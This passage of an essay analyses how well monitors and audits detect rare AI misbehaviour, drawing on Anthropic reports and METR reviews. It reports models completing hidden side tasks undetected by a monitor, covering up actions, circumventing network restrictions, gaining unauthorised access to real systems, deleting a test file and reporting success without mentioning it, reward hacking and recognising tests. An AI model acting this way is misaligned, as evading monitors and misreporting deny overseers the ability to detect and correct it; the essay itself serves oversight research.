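All these calculations assume that the monitoring catches every case, but cover-ups are hard to catch. SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model is told to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion, provides some evidence of how often monitoring fails. The monitor was based on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic says it resembles the one the company uses internally. Under realistic conditions, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in about 4% to 5% of attempts. This figure leaves out attempts that failed at the task, and it may not predict how well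 the monitor would catch a model that hid something on its own initiative.

The monitor also flagged about 2% of harmless transcripts. If it did the same in ordinary use, a behaviour that occurred in one transcript in 100,000 would account for at most one in 2,000 flags. Monitors that read text therefore have the same problem as features. A rate for "clear" cases also depends on how reviewers later handle the ambiguous ones.

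Features associated with concealment or evasion fired in all three cover-ups that Anthropic describes. These cases came from internal use, while the feature pipeline covered training, so they are the kind of independently found positives that an auditor needs to measure sensitivity. But with only three cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would extend down to 29%, even if the researchers had named the features in advance.

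Anthropic had much better data on more common behaviours. In a separate review, Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how concerning each summary was. The model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In 300,000 transcripts, that would be about 150 attempts and 30 successes. Those counts would be enough to estimate the rates to within about 8% and 18% respectively, provided the summaries didn't omit the evidence.

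### An incident outside the search

A monitor can also miss a case because nobody ran it on the transcripts that contain it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have been online. The search that assembled those transcripts had missed some, including the one that contained the fourth incident.

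Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 1.9%) that the scan flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Because only four incidents were already known, the exact confidence interval for the scan's sensitivity extends down to 40%, even though it found all four. The interval also assumes that these four were no easier to find than any others.

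This approach suits the behaviour well because a model that breaks into a system over the internet usually leaves an address in the transcript. Features might help detect deception, which leaves no such reliable trace, but only if the auditor runs them on every kind of transcript where it could occur.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. A low count of flagged cases from such a period would be weak evidence that few cases occurred.

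### Which tools Anthropic reported on which episodes

Anthropic used emotion vectors and an activation verbalizer alongside SAE features. Emotion vectors are directions in the model's activations that researchers find using stories about characters who feel a particular emotion. An activation verbalizer is a model trained to describe activations in words, and it sometimes invents details.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, compared which tools' results the card reports for each kind of misbehaviour. For destructive actions in coding sessions, the card reports results from all three tools. For the two cover-ups described above, it reports SAE features and the verbalizer's descriptions but no emotion vectors. For episodes in which repeated failure led to reward hacking, it reports emotion vectors but no SAE features.

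The missing results matter because the card's findings about emotions are hard to reconcile. Positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely, while a desperation vector rose before reward hacking. Something like emotion may drive the model's behaviour. Peiris argues that the evidence better fits another explanation, in which the model represents the kind of situation it is in and emotion vectors detect only the part people usually describe in emotional terms. If so, an alarm based on emotions could miss a calm, calculated cover-up.

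Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on the two cover-ups. If the vectors barely responded while the concealment features fired strongly, they would be a poor way to detect this behaviour. Peiris acknowledges that Anthropic may already have done this without publishing the result.

There is no evidence that Anthropic left out unfavourable results, but an auditor still needs to know which episodes a tool missed. If a tool responded to three of ten episodes and a developer published only those three, the tool would appear to work every time. Choosing features after reading a transcript creates a similar selection problem. With a long enough list of suspicious-sounding features, some will fire on many ordinary transcripts, so the auditor also needs to see how often they fire when the model behaves well.

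The card includes some useful negative results. In the database case, no concerning features were active when the model wrote the query that accidentally exposed the answer. Features associated with cheating became strongly active only after the answer appeared. Because both moments come from the same transcript, it is less likely that the features were responding to the general topic.

In another episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect the SAE was too small to have learned one. But a feature for knowingly breaking rules fired, so an auditor watching several related features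 might still have found the transcript.

### When tests differ from real use

Before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version for signs of misalignment. It found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later, in monitored use. Anthropic says it missed these because its automated auditor struggled to imitate very long sessions, many of the worst behaviours were too rare to appear in a small number of transcripts, and the small group with access couldn't reproduce the variety of ordinary use.

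Anthropic's main automated audit used 2,300 sessions per model. A random sample of that many ordinary sessions would have about a 2% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in one session in 100,000. The audit deliberately creates tempting situations, which makes it far more likely to find misbehaviour, but its results don't measure how often misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use.

Rates from ordinary use can be just as misleading about unusual settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 test runs of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine runs (21%), it went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.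 The exact 95% interval for that rate is 10% to 36% if the runs were independent.

By contrast, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,000, but part of that gap arises because one is measured per run and the other per completion. If a test run contained 200 completions, a 0.12% chance per completion would produce misbehaviour in 21% of runs. The gap would then still be large, at least a factor of 12. An auditor should therefore report rates separately for each setting and state the unit.

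A model that recognises tests is harder to audit, because it may behave better in them than in real use. Anthropic used the verbalizer on transcripts from Mythos Preview's main behavioural tests, and in about 29% of them found signs of unstated reasoning about whether the model was being tested. Awareness of being evaluated appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns in these tests, compared with about 0.3% of its turns in 465 transcripts of real coding work.

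The effect of test recognition on an upper bound depends on which tests the model recognises. If the model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test, the tests it recognises provide no evidence. If it recognises a random 29% of tests, the rule-of-three bound rises only from 3/n to about 4.2/n. But Anthropic found particularly high rates of recognition in some scenarios, including those where the model was threatened with shutdown or had a lot of autonomy in high-stakes situations. If the model recognised 95% of the tests for a dangerous behaviour, the bound for that behaviour would be 60/n.

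Anthropic also repeated the audit on an earlier version of the model while suppressing its internal representations of being tested. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly through cooperation with misuse. The effect on deception was small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. This is some evidence that recognition of tests wasn't hiding serious deception. But the researchers built a probe for test awareness in a similar way, and it agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the suppression may not have removed all test awareness.

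Features can also change between training and use. The SAE came from one snapshot of Mythos Preview, but the researchers studied several versions and found that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during post-training. An auditor may have to validate features again on each version, as with Hoffend's concealment features.

### Finding leads and claiming safety

Anthropic presents the flagged transcripts as case studies and as evidence that monitoring activations can be useful during training. Low precision matters little for this purpose, because a language model can sort thousands of flags cheaply and a single good one may reveal a bug in a training scenario or an unwanted behavior that developers can correct. Monitoring is therefore worth keeping even though it can't also measure a one-in-a-million rate.

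A lack of alarming leads is difficult to use as part of an argument that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's alignment assessment is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations. Sampling can support that claim fairly well. If misalignment were visible in even 1% of transcripts, a reviewer who could recognise it would probably find it in a random sample of a few hundred.

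Sampling reveals much less about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from such misalignment is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges that this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

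METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They thought the evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment confidently, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

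If a method would probably produce a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or moderate, that rating provides little evidence of which it is. Anthropic could address this by planting known cases of misbehaviour among ordinary transcripts and publishing how many its monitors found, although planted cases may be easier to find than real ones.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR couldn't check the underlying transcripts. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR's conclusions didn't change during publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had judged the risk from earlier models to be low, but raised a similar concern that the evaluations might miss misaligned reasoning.

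Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outside auditors could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A claim such as "fewer than 0.001% of interactions" is closer to being testable than most, but an auditor can't test it without knowing what counted as an interaction, how many there were and how the monitor performed on known cases.

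METR may now be able to get such information. On October 15, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic will have no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. The access could allow METR to draw its own random sample of unflagged transcripts and see what the monitors missed, though it doesn't answer the review's criticisms.
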